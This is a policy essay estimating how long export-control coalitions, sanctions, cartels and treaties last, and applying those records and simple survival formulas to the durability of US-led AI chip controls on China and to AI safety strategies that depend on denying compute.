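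American aid held CoCom together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. Under an American law, countries that sold restricted goods to the communist bloc could lose their aid, but no president ever cut off aid under it. The allies stayed in CoCom after the United States lost this leverage because they still considered the coalition useful.

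ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom worked for all practical purposes. Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, cite the same controls as evidence that international cooperation doesn't guarantee success. The two may be applying different tests, since controls can keep a rival's technology behind for decades without changing its policies. A safety strategy that depends on a lead requires only the technological gap.

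### The stricter list for China

In 1952, during the Korean War, CoCom's members set up a separate committee, ChinCom, to restrict trade with China more tightly than trade with the Soviet Union. ChinaTalk describes the restrictions on China as a punitive embargo in response to a war, whereas CoCom was preparing for a long contest with another superpower.

The Korean War ended in 1953, and from 1954 commercial interests pressed for a looser embargo. According to a US government paper published by the CIA, the pressure came mainly from Britain, Japan, France and West Germany. These governments also objected in principle to treating one communist country worse than another. In 1957, five years after ChinCom's creation, Britain abandoned the stricter list for China and most of the other allies followed. The United States kept its total embargo until 1971, but from 1957 until 1969 China could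 buy from America's allies anything that the ordinary CoCom list allowed.

A second attempt lasted about as long. In 1969 the members again made licences harder to get for China than for the Soviet Union, this time for 42 items that might help China test nuclear weapons. By March 1975 they had removed every item except computers from this list, according to records in several member countries' archives (Gong 2025, *Computers for China*).

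Computers stayed on the list longest because they had obvious military uses and the United States had led the industry. In October 1968 the American delegation argued that China should get no computers covered by the controls. But Britain was paying about half the cost of its companies' research into high-performance computers and wanted export markets for them, and Japanese companies were building machines as sophisticated as IBM's. Both governments had reason to oppose the restriction and to fear that another ally would sell first. Gong argues that this competition and the members' cooperation in approving one another's sales wore down the embargo.

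### The Siberian pipeline

In 1982 the United States tried to make its allies restrict trade with the Soviet Union more than they wanted to. Poland's communist government had declared martial law in December 1981. NATO had been planning sanctions in case Soviet troops invaded, but it had no agreed response to repression by the Polish government (Nephew 2019, *Transatlantic Sanctions Policy*). On 29 December, the Reagan administration suspended licences for exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, giving its allies about five hours' warning.

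The suspension threatened a planned pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. European companies were making equipment for it, much of it with American technology. Forecasters expected the pipeline to help double Western Europe's imports of Soviet gas by 1988. American officials feared that the gas would give Moscow leverage. European governments wanted an alternative to Middle Eastern oil, jobs for their manufacturers and calmer relations with the Soviet Union.

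Reagan extended the ban, effective 22 June 1982, to foreign affiliates of American companies and foreign companies using American patents or licences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline Info Pack* (1982). European governments backed their companies, and the British firm John Brown Engineering had its equipment loaded onto a Soviet freighter despite the ban. Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November, less than five months after extending them. The day before, he wrote to the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, calling a new allied agreement on trade with the East "a victory for the Western Alliance" (Reagan, 1982). Nephew concludes that the effort to stop Europe's gas investments and purchases failed.

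CoCom outlasted the pipeline dispute by more than 11 years. The dispute ended American pressure for one additional restriction, but the items the allies already agreed on stayed under embargo. Hufbauer and colleagues advise governments not to cancel existing contracts except in extreme situations. They also note that Britain and others began passing laws in the 1980s to stop their companies from obeying American orders like those in the pipeline dispute.

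### Three groups that still exist

Three export-control groups founded since the 1970s are still running, so their full lifespans are unknown. All three rely on their members to apply shared guidelines, and none can veto a member's sale.

| Group | Founded | Age in 2026 | Members | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | 51 years | 48 | Nuclear material, equipment and related technology |
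| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 39 years | 35 | Missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | 30 years | 42 | Conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses |

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Since then Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have built bombs, though South Africa later dismantled its weapons. Pakistan obtained uranium enrichment designs and parts from Europe and tested its weapons in 1998. Many countries with the necessary industry never built bombs, but alliances, inspections and the Non-Proliferation Treaty also discouraged them, so nobody can say how many years the suppliers alone delayed the spread of nuclear weapons. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main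 restriction, 34 years after the test that prompted the group's founding.

In one case from the missile regime, Russia agreed in 1991 to sell India rocket engines that burn very cold liquid fuel, along with the technology to make them. Under American pressure, it withdrew the technology in 1993 but still supplied finished engines. India first flew its own engine successfully in January 2014, about 20 years after the refusal. The refusal didn't necessarily delay India by 20 years, since India would have needed time to learn to make the engines even with Russian help, and the Russian engines made a substitute less urgent. But the case shows that a determined country can need two decades to replace one difficult component.

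The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded CoCom and admitted Russia, formerly CoCom's main target. Members tell one another about certain sales, but one member may sell what another has refused to sell. Because members change the control lists by consensus, Russia can block additions aimed at itself. The arrangement will likely last a long time, partly because its members have to do little.

### START and the Iran deal

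Plans for an AI treaty more often cite arms agreements, in which rivals limit themselves instead of withholding goods from someone else. Two American–Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons spanned 1994 to 2026, with a 14-month gap between them. START I took effect in December 1994 and expired in December 2009. New START took effect in February 2011. Russia suspended it in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and it expired in February 2026, as Astral Codex Ten also reports.

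The United States and Russia stopped inspecting each other's nuclear bases under New START in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The treaty was formally in force for 15 years, but inspections took place for only nine. The nine-year figure is more relevant to an AI treaty that relies on inspectors in data centres.

The deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme took effect in January 2016. The United States, under a new president, withdrew 28 months later, in May 2018. Iran kept to the main limits for about another year and then began to exceed them, but the agreement formally remained in effect until 2025.

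These treaties also required less than a halt to AI development would. START I and New START let both countries keep thousands of nuclear warheads, enough to destroy each other, so neither had to fear that a modest violation would be decisive. A country that secretly violated an AI halt might gain an overwhelming advantage, which would make its rival more willing to withdraw at the first suspicion of cheating.

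### The wartime coalitions

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that defensive military coalitions are a better model for the institute's treaty than nonproliferation, because they show rivals working together against a common danger. It lists seven such coalitions. The table uses the paper's dates and adds how each coalition ended.

| Coalition | Dates | Years | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
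| Hellenic League against Persia | 481–479 BC | 2 | The Greeks defeated the invasion |
| Holy League against the Ottomans | 1571–1573 | 2 | Venice made a separate peace |
| Crimean War alliance against Russia | 1854–1856 | 2 | Peace treaty |
| Allies in the First World War | 1914–1918 | 4 | Victory, after Russia had left |
| Allies in the Second World War | 1939–1945 | 6 | Victory |
| Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan | 1936–1946 | 10 | Japan's defeat, then civil war |
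| Coalition against ISIS | 2014–2019 | 5 | ISIS lost its territory |

The average is 4.4 years. Even that overstates some effective lives, since the Chinese Nationalists and Communists were fighting each other again by 1941.

The examples support MIRI's claim that bitter rivals can cooperate quickly, but they are much weaker evidence that cooperation could last the decades MIRI thinks a halt might need. MIRI says that coalitions last only as long as the threat they face, and most of these coalitions ended soon after the enemy's defeat. The threat behind an AI halt would remain until researchers could build superintelligence safely, so the halt's members would have to stay frightened for much longer. MIRI also concedes that people might not see the danger from AI as clear, external or possible to defeat. The list also leaves out rivals who faced a common enemy and failed to unite.

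The low average isn't a fair prediction either, because a wartime coalition that wins in two years has succeeded, whereas a supplier coalition that ends after two years has probably failed. The Holy League broke up after two years because a member left, so its duration measures how long the coalition could hold, while the Hellenic League's two years measure how long the war took.

### How long sanctions last

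Hufbauer and colleagues studied 174 cases of economic sanctions, divided into 204 episodes, that began between 1914 and 2000. They counted an episode as a success if the country imposing the sanctions achieved at least part of its aim and the sanctions contributed substantially. About a third met this generous standard.

| Aim | Average length of successes | Average length of failures |
|---|---|---|
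| Modest change of policy | 3.5 years | 6.5 years |
| Stopping a military adventure | 1.3 years | 6.1 years |
| Weakening a country's military potential | 6.2 years | 11.7 years |
| All aims | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

Weakening a rival's military potential is the aim closest to chip denial. Episodes with that aim lasted about ten years on average if a third of them succeeded, compared with seven years for the whole sample.

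These averages measure how long sanctions lasted, which can be much longer than a coalition's effective life. The United States can keep its own sanctions in force after its allies have resumed trading, as it did with China after 1957. The United Nations embargo on Iraq began in 1990 with almost universal support and formally ended in 2003, but Hufbauer and colleagues found that it was badly weakened by 1999, so it was effective for nine years at most.

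Averages can also be too low, because the longest cases may not have ended. The dataset *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018* covers 399 cases that were in force in 1990 or began later. Governments had lifted more than 73 percent of them by 2018, but some of the others, such as Western arms embargoes against China, had run for decades. The Loop's *Why terminating sanctions is more difficult than initiating them* describes the lifting of sanctions as rare. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the dataset, because governments can lift most sanctions eventually and still lift few in any one year.

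The design of sanctions also seems to affect how long they last. Attia and Grauvogel analyzed the same dataset and found that sanctions lasted significantly longer when the governments imposing them changed their goals or invested in monitoring, and were shorter when the conditions for ending them were clearly stated. A chip coalition without a defined end point might therefore last longer, though perhaps only because nobody can tell when it has achieved its purpose.

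### How long cartels last

Cartels, which are groups of companies that agree to limit supply or fix prices, face the same temptation as a chip coalition because each member could gain by selling while the others hold back. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of earlier research, found that cartels lasted about five years on average. Many collapsed within a year, many others lasted five to ten years, and a few lasted for decades.

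Levenstein and Suslow's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. These lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven. The sample probably leaves out many short cartels because they end before anyone notices them. Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* reports that, by most estimates, authorities discover between 10 and 33 percent of cartels.

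Prosecutors or regulators ended almost 80 percent of the 81 cartels, a danger that a government-backed chip coalition doesn't face. Among the rest, cartels lasted an average of 6.4 years when they collapsed because outsiders took their customers, and 7.7 years when they collapsed because members cheated. The vitamin B6 cartel lost its power within about two years once China could produce in volume. China's share of the world market rose from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993, and the cartel's members then gave up.

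A cartel's members profit from restricting sales, whereas chip companies lose money by refusing Chinese customers, so cartel lifetimes may overestimate how long a chip coalition would last. On the other hand, cartels have to enforce their agreements in secret, while governments can use export licences, customs officers and courts.

### Turning an average into a chance

Suppose a coalition has the same chance of breaking up every year, however old it is. If its average life is *m* years, the chance that it lasts at least *t* years is

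*S*(*t*) = e^(−*t*/*m*).

The next table applies this to several averages from the record.

| Average life *m* | Where it comes from | Chance of 3 years | Chance of 10 years | Chance of 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Older cartel studies; close to MIRI's wartime coalitions | 55% | 14% | under 1% |
| 8 years | Convicted international cartels | 69% | 29% | 4% |
| 10 years | Sanctions to weaken a military | 74% | 37% | 8% |
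| 15 years | The formal life of START I or New START | 82% | 51% | 19% |
| 44 years | CoCom's formal life | 93% | 80% | 57% |

The choice of comparison makes little difference over three years but a large difference over 25. The last row is based on a single coalition, whose members had stopped withholding many items long before it ended.

The formula also gives the average life that a strategy needs for a chosen level of confidence *p*:

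*m* = *t* / ln(1/*p*).

A government that wants an 80 percent chance of success needs a coalition with an average life about 4.5 times as long as the strategy. That is 13 years for a three-year strategy, 45 years for a ten-year strategy and 112 years for a 25-year strategy. Only CoCom and the Nuclear Suppliers Group have formally lasted about 45 years or more, and nothing in the record has lasted close to 112.

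### Why the risk changes with age

The formula fits the convicted cartels poorly. With an average life of 8.1 years, it predicts that 22 percent would end within two years, but just under 10 percent did. It also predicts that 54 percent of those that lasted five years would reach ten, but only a third did. The cartels' risk of ending rose with age, though short-lived cartels missing from the data make the early risk look lower than it was.

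Levenstein and Suslow's survey identifies two risks that move in opposite directions as a cartel ages. Members sometimes quarrel less over how to share the gains as they learn to work together, but outsiders get more time to build competing factories. In a chip coalition, governments may likewise get better at coordinating their rules while Chinese suppliers get closer to volume production.

The risk of breakup can also seem to fall with age simply because the weakest coalitions break up first. Suppose half of all new coalitions are weak, with an average life of two years, and half are strong, with an average life of 20. A new coalition then has a 31 percent chance of lasting ten years. After five years, about nine in ten of the survivors are strong, so a surviving coalition has a 55 percent chance of lasting another ten, even if it has not become any more stable.

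Political events also affect how long these arrangements last. CoCom's list shrank after the fighting in Korea stopped, and the United States left the Iran deal after an election. *The Termination of International Sanctions* (2020) found that changes of leadership in the country imposing sanctions make it more likely to give up. If each new president had a one-in-four chance of abandoning a policy, the policy would have a 56 percent chance of surviving two changes of president and a 42 percent chance of surviving three. Because the risk comes mostly at known dates, a three-year strategy is safer than the formula implies if it falls within one president's term and riskier if it spans a change of president.

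### What the longer-lived coalitions had in common

In the clearest cases, coalitions lasted longer when their members shared a threat. CoCom lasted until its members stopped fearing the Soviet Union, while its stricter rules for China lost support soon after the Korean War, which had prompted them. In 1982 the allies all saw the Soviet Union as a threat but disagreed about whether buying its gas was dangerous. The members of a coalition therefore need to agree on why a particular sale is harmful, which is harder than agreeing on who the adversary is.

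Low cost also helped CoCom, since trade with the Soviet bloc was a small part of most members' commerce and its exceptions reduced the cost further. The evidence from sanctions is less clear. Hufbauer and colleagues scored the cost to the countries imposing sanctions from 1 (a net gain) to 4 (a major loss). Among sanctions meant to weaken a military, the successes averaged 2.9 and the failures 2.4. Governments will probably bear heavier costs when they take a threat more seriously, so high cost may reflect commitment rather than cause success. High cost is still risky when the organiser feels the threat but its allies bear most of it.

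The number of suppliers matters because one seller may be enough to end denial. If each of *n* essential suppliers would hold out for *m* years on average, and each decides independently, the first one sells after *m*/*n* years on average. Three suppliers that would each hold out for 15 years on average would stay together for an average of only five. Real governments influence one another, which can make a coalition last longer or end sooner. Most of CoCom's members followed Britain in 1957, but before that, shared loyalty to the United States had kept them all complying. Hufbauer and colleagues conclude that larger coalitions are harder to sustain. The convicted cartels averaged only 7.4 members, usually in industries where the four largest firms held most of the market.

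Payments to members may also help a coalition last. About a third of the convicted cartels compensated members whose sales fell short of their agreed share, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against cheating were more likely to break up, but cartels retaliate mostly when they are already in trouble, so retaliation may be more a symptom of the break-up than its cause. American aid to Western Europe in CoCom's early years worked somewhat like compensation, and the pipeline sanctions against European companies were a form of retaliation.

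## How firmly the present chip controls hold

No treaty binds the governments that restrict chip sales to China. Each issues its own licences, and no committee like CoCom's decides on exceptions. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over many goods that foreign companies make with American technology. The controls therefore last only while Washington wants them and its partners agree or at least comply. Since 2019 the partners have mostly expanded their restrictions, while the United States has both tightened and loosened its own.

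### Seven years of changes

| Date | Government | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Withholds the licence for SMIC's first EUV machine | Tighter |
| October 2022 | United States | Requires licences for the best AI chips and for equipment going to advanced Chinese fabs | Tighter |
| July 2023 | Japan | Requires licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for the best immersion machines | Tighter |
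| October 2023 | United States | Adds the weakened chips that Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Adds older advanced immersion machines | Tighter |
| December 2024 | United States | Restricts high-bandwidth memory | Tighter |
| April 2025 | United States | Requires licences for Nvidia's H20, a still weaker chip | Tighter |
| July 2025 | United States | Promises to grant H20 licences | Looser |
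| January 2026 | United States | Considers sales of the much faster H200 case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | United States | Requires licences for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | Tighter |

For seven years no Dutch government has let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, while the set of AI chips that China may buy has changed at least once every 18 months. Blocking EUV sales is easier to sustain because it needs only one government to refuse licences to one company, which has customers elsewhere for its machines. AI chips are harder to block because Nvidia sells them by the million and American presidents have found them useful in trade talks.

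### The United States as a possible defector

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below the October 2023 export limits. It has about 15 percent of the H100's peak speed but faster memory, so it is more useful for running models than for training them. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell it to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against the decision, and the administration reversed it in July. In August the administration agreed to grant licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

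President Trump went further in December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, and agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's peak speed. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that the rule that followed in January 2026 capped sales to China at half the quantity sold to American customers and required an independent American laboratory to test the chips. The government also collected a 25 percent tariff when the chips passed through the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales.

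Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those chips provide roughly as much compute as Huawei's whole output for 2026.

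None of the approved H200s had shipped by May. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

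In 2026 the H200 stayed out of China mainly because Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to use domestic chips, refused to let in a chip that the United States had offered. In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. If the Chinese government let them in, they would add compute equal to about two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 production. China may become more willing to accept American chips, since Huawei can't meet domestic demand.

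The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At an assumed $25,000 each, they would cost $15 billion, six times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may not yet have counted undelivered chips as sales, or the figure may be too high.

A scandal led Washington to change direction in November 2026. The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. Megaspeed had already been accused of helping supply restricted chips to China. Huang acknowledged an affair with her and resigned, but Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later under pressure from Trump. Beijing has denied trying to spy on him, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Within weeks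 the Commerce Department had issued the rule on foreign data centres and blacklisted Megaspeed.

The same administration may loosen the controls again. In its announcement, the department describes the data-centre rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (BIS, 2026). The law firm WilmerHale sees a split between agencies in that wording (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

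### What the talks with China put on the table

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the first two meetings produced a framework for $30 billion of tariff reductions, new bodies to manage trade and investment, better communication about AI risks and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

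No public agreement from these meetings relaxes the chip controls, and the Chinese summary of the Shenzhen talks didn't mention chips. But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that Trump suggested China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years. Nvidia had already asked to sell China these chips, which are one generation newer than the H200, and the administration refused. Some safety strategies need denial to last about two or three years, so a government relying on one can't treat the present refusal as settled.

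China's bargaining power comes largely from minerals. In 2025 it banned exports of many critical minerals to the United States and restricted sales of rare earths, which manufacturers need for strong magnets. It then suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, but the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. After the data-centre rule appeared, the Chinese commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures.

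Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that Beijing should hold back because Trump is its best hope of stopping further controls. That gives China a reason to save its mineral restrictions for a measure it fears more, such as a ban on servicing chipmaking machines. The United States will also remain exposed to such restrictions for some time. From 1 January 2027, a law will bar the Defense Department from buying Chinese rare-earth magnets, but RealClearDefense's *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026) criticizes contractors' trade associations for wanting to delay it.

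### Where the four main partners stand

| Partner | What it can withhold | Business at stake in China | Main Chinese means of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV and immersion lithography machines | ASML: about 20 percent of revenue in 2026, up to $9 billion | Penalties for companies that obey foreign sanctions; supplies of simple chips |
| Japan | Equipment for coating, etching and cleaning wafers; photoresist | Tokyo Electron: about two-fifths of revenue in the year to March 2025 | Rare earths |
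| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Samsung and SK Hynix plants that make a large part of each company's ordinary memory | The plants themselves; consumer boycotts |
| Taiwan | Advanced chip fabrication | TSMC: about a tenth of revenue in 2024 | Blockade or invasion |

The Netherlands accepts chip controls but objects to Washington setting them. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML has its headquarters, and that the European Commission also wants Congress to drop a bill on chipmaking machines. In Beijing on 25 November, the Dutch foreign minister said the Netherlands aimed to keep the bill from passing.

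The commercial cost of siding with Washington has fallen. Chinese customers bought 40 percent of the equipment ASML sold in 2024, and they provided 19 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that ASML puts its service revenue in China at $1–1.5 billion a year. If ASML's $9 billion of Chinese sales is a fifth of its revenue, servicing in China brings in only 2 or 3 percent of the total. ASML's finance chief put the cost of a servicing ban at 14 to 15 percent, but that probably includes lost sales of machines.

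ASML also faces Chinese decrees that penalise companies for complying with foreign sanctions, so obeying US rules could put it in breach of Chinese law. In October 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China retaliated by blocking exports of the company's chips, European carmakers ran short, and the Dutch suspended the takeover order within weeks.

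Some Japanese companies rely on China even more than ASML does. China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010, which sharply raised world prices. Japan's 2023 export-control list covers machines but not photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography needs, for which Chinese fabs depend heavily on Japanese suppliers. Photoresist lasts only months in storage, so withholding it would hurt those fabs much sooner than withholding new machines. It would also be far more aggressive than any step Japan has taken so far, and China could respond by restricting rare earths.

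South Korea matters most for the memory bottleneck. The American export rule of December 2024 covers Samsung and SK Hynix because they make high-bandwidth memory with American technology. Both also run large memory plants in China and need American permission to bring in new equipment. Washington replaced their open-ended permission with yearly approvals for 2026, so it can put pressure on them every year. China can also punish Korean companies. After South Korea agreed to host an American missile-defence system in 2016, Chinese authorities closed many of the Korean group Lotte's stores in China.

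**Taiwan** put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted customers in 2025, after TSMC had unknowingly made processors for Huawei through a shell company. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips are AI processors for data centres, and the November 2026 rule makes it harder for TSMC to accept doubtful orders by leaving factories fewer ways to show otherwise when the designer lacks approval (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Taiwan is the least likely of the four to abandon the controls because it relies on the United States for its defence, but war could still stop its factories from supplying anyone.

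South Korea and Taiwan would probably follow American rules as long as the United States enforces them, but they might have little reason to continue if it stopped. Chatham House argues that American reversals on export controls have already made it hard for partners to plan. A Dutch or Japanese minister who blocks a domestic company's sale to a country has to explain why Nvidia may sell there.

### The bills before Congress

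In December 2026 Congress was close to making the controls harder for a president to undo. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The last senator whose approval they needed gave it on 3 December. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump would have to sign because he wants the defence money, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). But the bills were not yet law, and in 2025 Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed from the defence bill.

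| Bill | What it would do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad | Apparently leaves the H200 to case-by-case licensing |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad | Nvidia and others have called tracking untested |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment, then impose them if they don't | Now allows servicing with American permission |

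It is unclear how long the Blackwell ban would last. Eastland gives at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues call the updated ban permanent. If it lasts only 18 months from the end of 2026, it would expire in mid-2028, during Trump's term and close to when he suggested sales might begin. According to an earlier description of the bill in The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, Congress would also have a larger part in reviewing changes to export rules. If that provision survives in the final text, it would matter more than the ban itself, because the executive branch made both loosenings so far on its own.

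According to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026), the MATCH Act's 150-day deadline for allies allows an extension of up to 90 days. If Trump signed the act in late December, the first deadline would fall in May 2027 and the last in August. The original text required the government to refuse licences for repairs and software updates at the listed Chinese plants. The softened version still requires licences but lets the government grant them. Ending maintenance is the quickest way to reduce Chinese chip production, and the final bill would leave that decision to the same officials who approved exports of the H200.

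A servicing ban might also achieve less than its supporters expect. According to a pseudonymous lithography specialist cited in a Hindustan Times article, ASML's abandoned machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them. Chinese fabs' yields would presumably still suffer while the company learned.

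### How much compute gets through

| Route | Reported size | Rough size in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed sales in 2024 | About 1 million weakened Nvidia chips (AI Frontiers) | 150,000 |
| Licensed sales, late July to late October 2026 | $2.4 billion (Financial Express) | Up to 100,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 (Financial Express) | 600,000, not yet in use |
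| Smuggling up to 2025 | A guess of 100,000 to 1 million H100s (Scher and colleagues) | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Foreign data centres, 2027 | $44–62 billion of Nvidia revenue at risk from the new rule (Jefferies, an investment bank) | At most 4–6 million |

The first row treats the chips as H20s and compares peak speeds, and the second assumes that all the money was spent on H200s at $25,000 each. The last row is much less certain. It starts from a Jefferies forecast in dollars, reported in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Dividing that forecast by about $40,000, the price of a B300 implied by Epoch AI's comparison, gives 1.1 to 1.6 million chips. Each chip Nvidia made in 2026 was equivalent to about four H100s on average, so the total is 4 to 6 million H100 equivalents. The true amount rented to Chinese companies must be smaller, since Nvidia's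 revenue includes networking equipment and the rule also affects customers who have nothing to do with China.

Even a quarter of that ceiling would exceed both the supply from any other route and Huawei's output for 2026. The Institute for Progress projects that China will have about 5.7 million H100-equivalents of American-designed compute in 2027. Licensed sales at 2026 levels can account for little of this, so most would have to come from older stock, smuggling and rental.

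Chip rental grew because the rules seemed to allow it. In October 2023 the United States barred exports of advanced chips to third countries for companies headquartered in China, but did not say whether the ban covered renting out the chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS now says that such rental has been illegal since 2023.

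*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the new rule applies when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, gives Chinese companies more compute than about 750 H100s provide. Training GPT-4 took about 33 times as many chips, so the limit is strict enough to hinder frontier training, but it is far too loose for a strategy that denies a fixed capability. In a little over two weeks, a customer with 750 H100s could finish the largest training run that MIRI's draft treaty permits.

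Enforcement is in greater doubt. Data centres already above the limit must obtain licences by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future purchases. But BIS had earlier told companies that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. A company could therefore argue in court that BIS lacks the authority to impose the rule. The remote-access provisions in the AI Overwatch Act would make such a challenge harder.

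Nvidia may lose little from the rule. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said the backlog of orders for its newest chips meant the rule would not reduce total revenue. As long as demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell the chips China can't have to other buyers. If demand elsewhere fell, Nvidia would again have a reason to lobby for sales to China.

### Signs of weakening or strengthening

| When | Weakening | Strengthening |
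|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2027, when the trade truce expires | Washington trades chip licences for minerals or tariff cuts | The two governments extend the truce and leave the controls alone |
| 17 February 2027, the data-centre deadline | BIS licenses most existing customers, or a court suspends the rule | Operators drop large Chinese customers, and imports to South-East Asia fall |
| May to August 2027, if the MATCH Act becomes law in December | Washington grants exemptions, or allies tell companies not to comply | The Netherlands and Japan adopt matching rules of their own |
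| End of 2027 | South Korean plants receive broad permission for new equipment while memory exports to China rise | Seoul publishes its own limits on high-bandwidth memory |
| Mid-2028, if the Blackwell ban lasts 18 months | Congress lets it lapse | Congress renews it or adds the H200 |
| January 2029 | A new president reopens chip sales | The new president keeps the controls |

Deliveries are better evidence of how firmly the controls hold than government announcements are. The American government approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of H200s to China in 2026, but almost none arrived, and Dutch ministers denounced the MATCH Act while still enforcing their own bans. The figures to track are Nvidia's revenue from China, the number of H200s that clear Chinese customs, ASML's sales and service income in China, and chip imports to South-East Asia relative to the data centres that open there.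 A rise in all four would mean that the effort to deny China computing power was failing, even if no government had changed its rules.

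## Which strategies work if denial lasts only a few years

American chip controls could loosen as early as 2027 in a trade deal, or in 2028 if a ban lapses. China will probably need until the 2030s to replace the lithography machines it cannot buy. The damage an early end to denial would do to a safety strategy depends on when dangerous AI arrives, and forecasts of that date differ by more than 20 years.

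### The test

Denial has to last until the year dangerous AI arrives, *A*, plus the years of work the strategy needs, *N*. It ends in the earliest of three years: *B*, when suppliers stop withholding compute; *S*, when China makes its own substitutes in useful volume; and *F*, when the capability needs so little compute that the target already has enough. A strategy passes if

min(*B*, *S*, *F*) ≥ *A* + *N*.

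Suppose suppliers would keep denying China compute until 2033, China will have substitutes in 2031, and falling compute needs don't matter. Denial then ends in 2031. If dangerous AI arrives in 2029 and the strategy needs one more year, denial lasts a year longer than needed. Persuading suppliers to hold out until 2040 would not extend it, because China would still have substitutes in 2031.

Which of the three years comes first depends on the strategy. For a national lead, *B* probably comes first, because Huawei's output would have to outgrow Nvidia's before China caught up. For nonproliferation, *F* comes first. It falls only about two years after *A* for a group with a hundredth of the compute it needs. Because *F* moves with *A*, a later arrival doesn't help.

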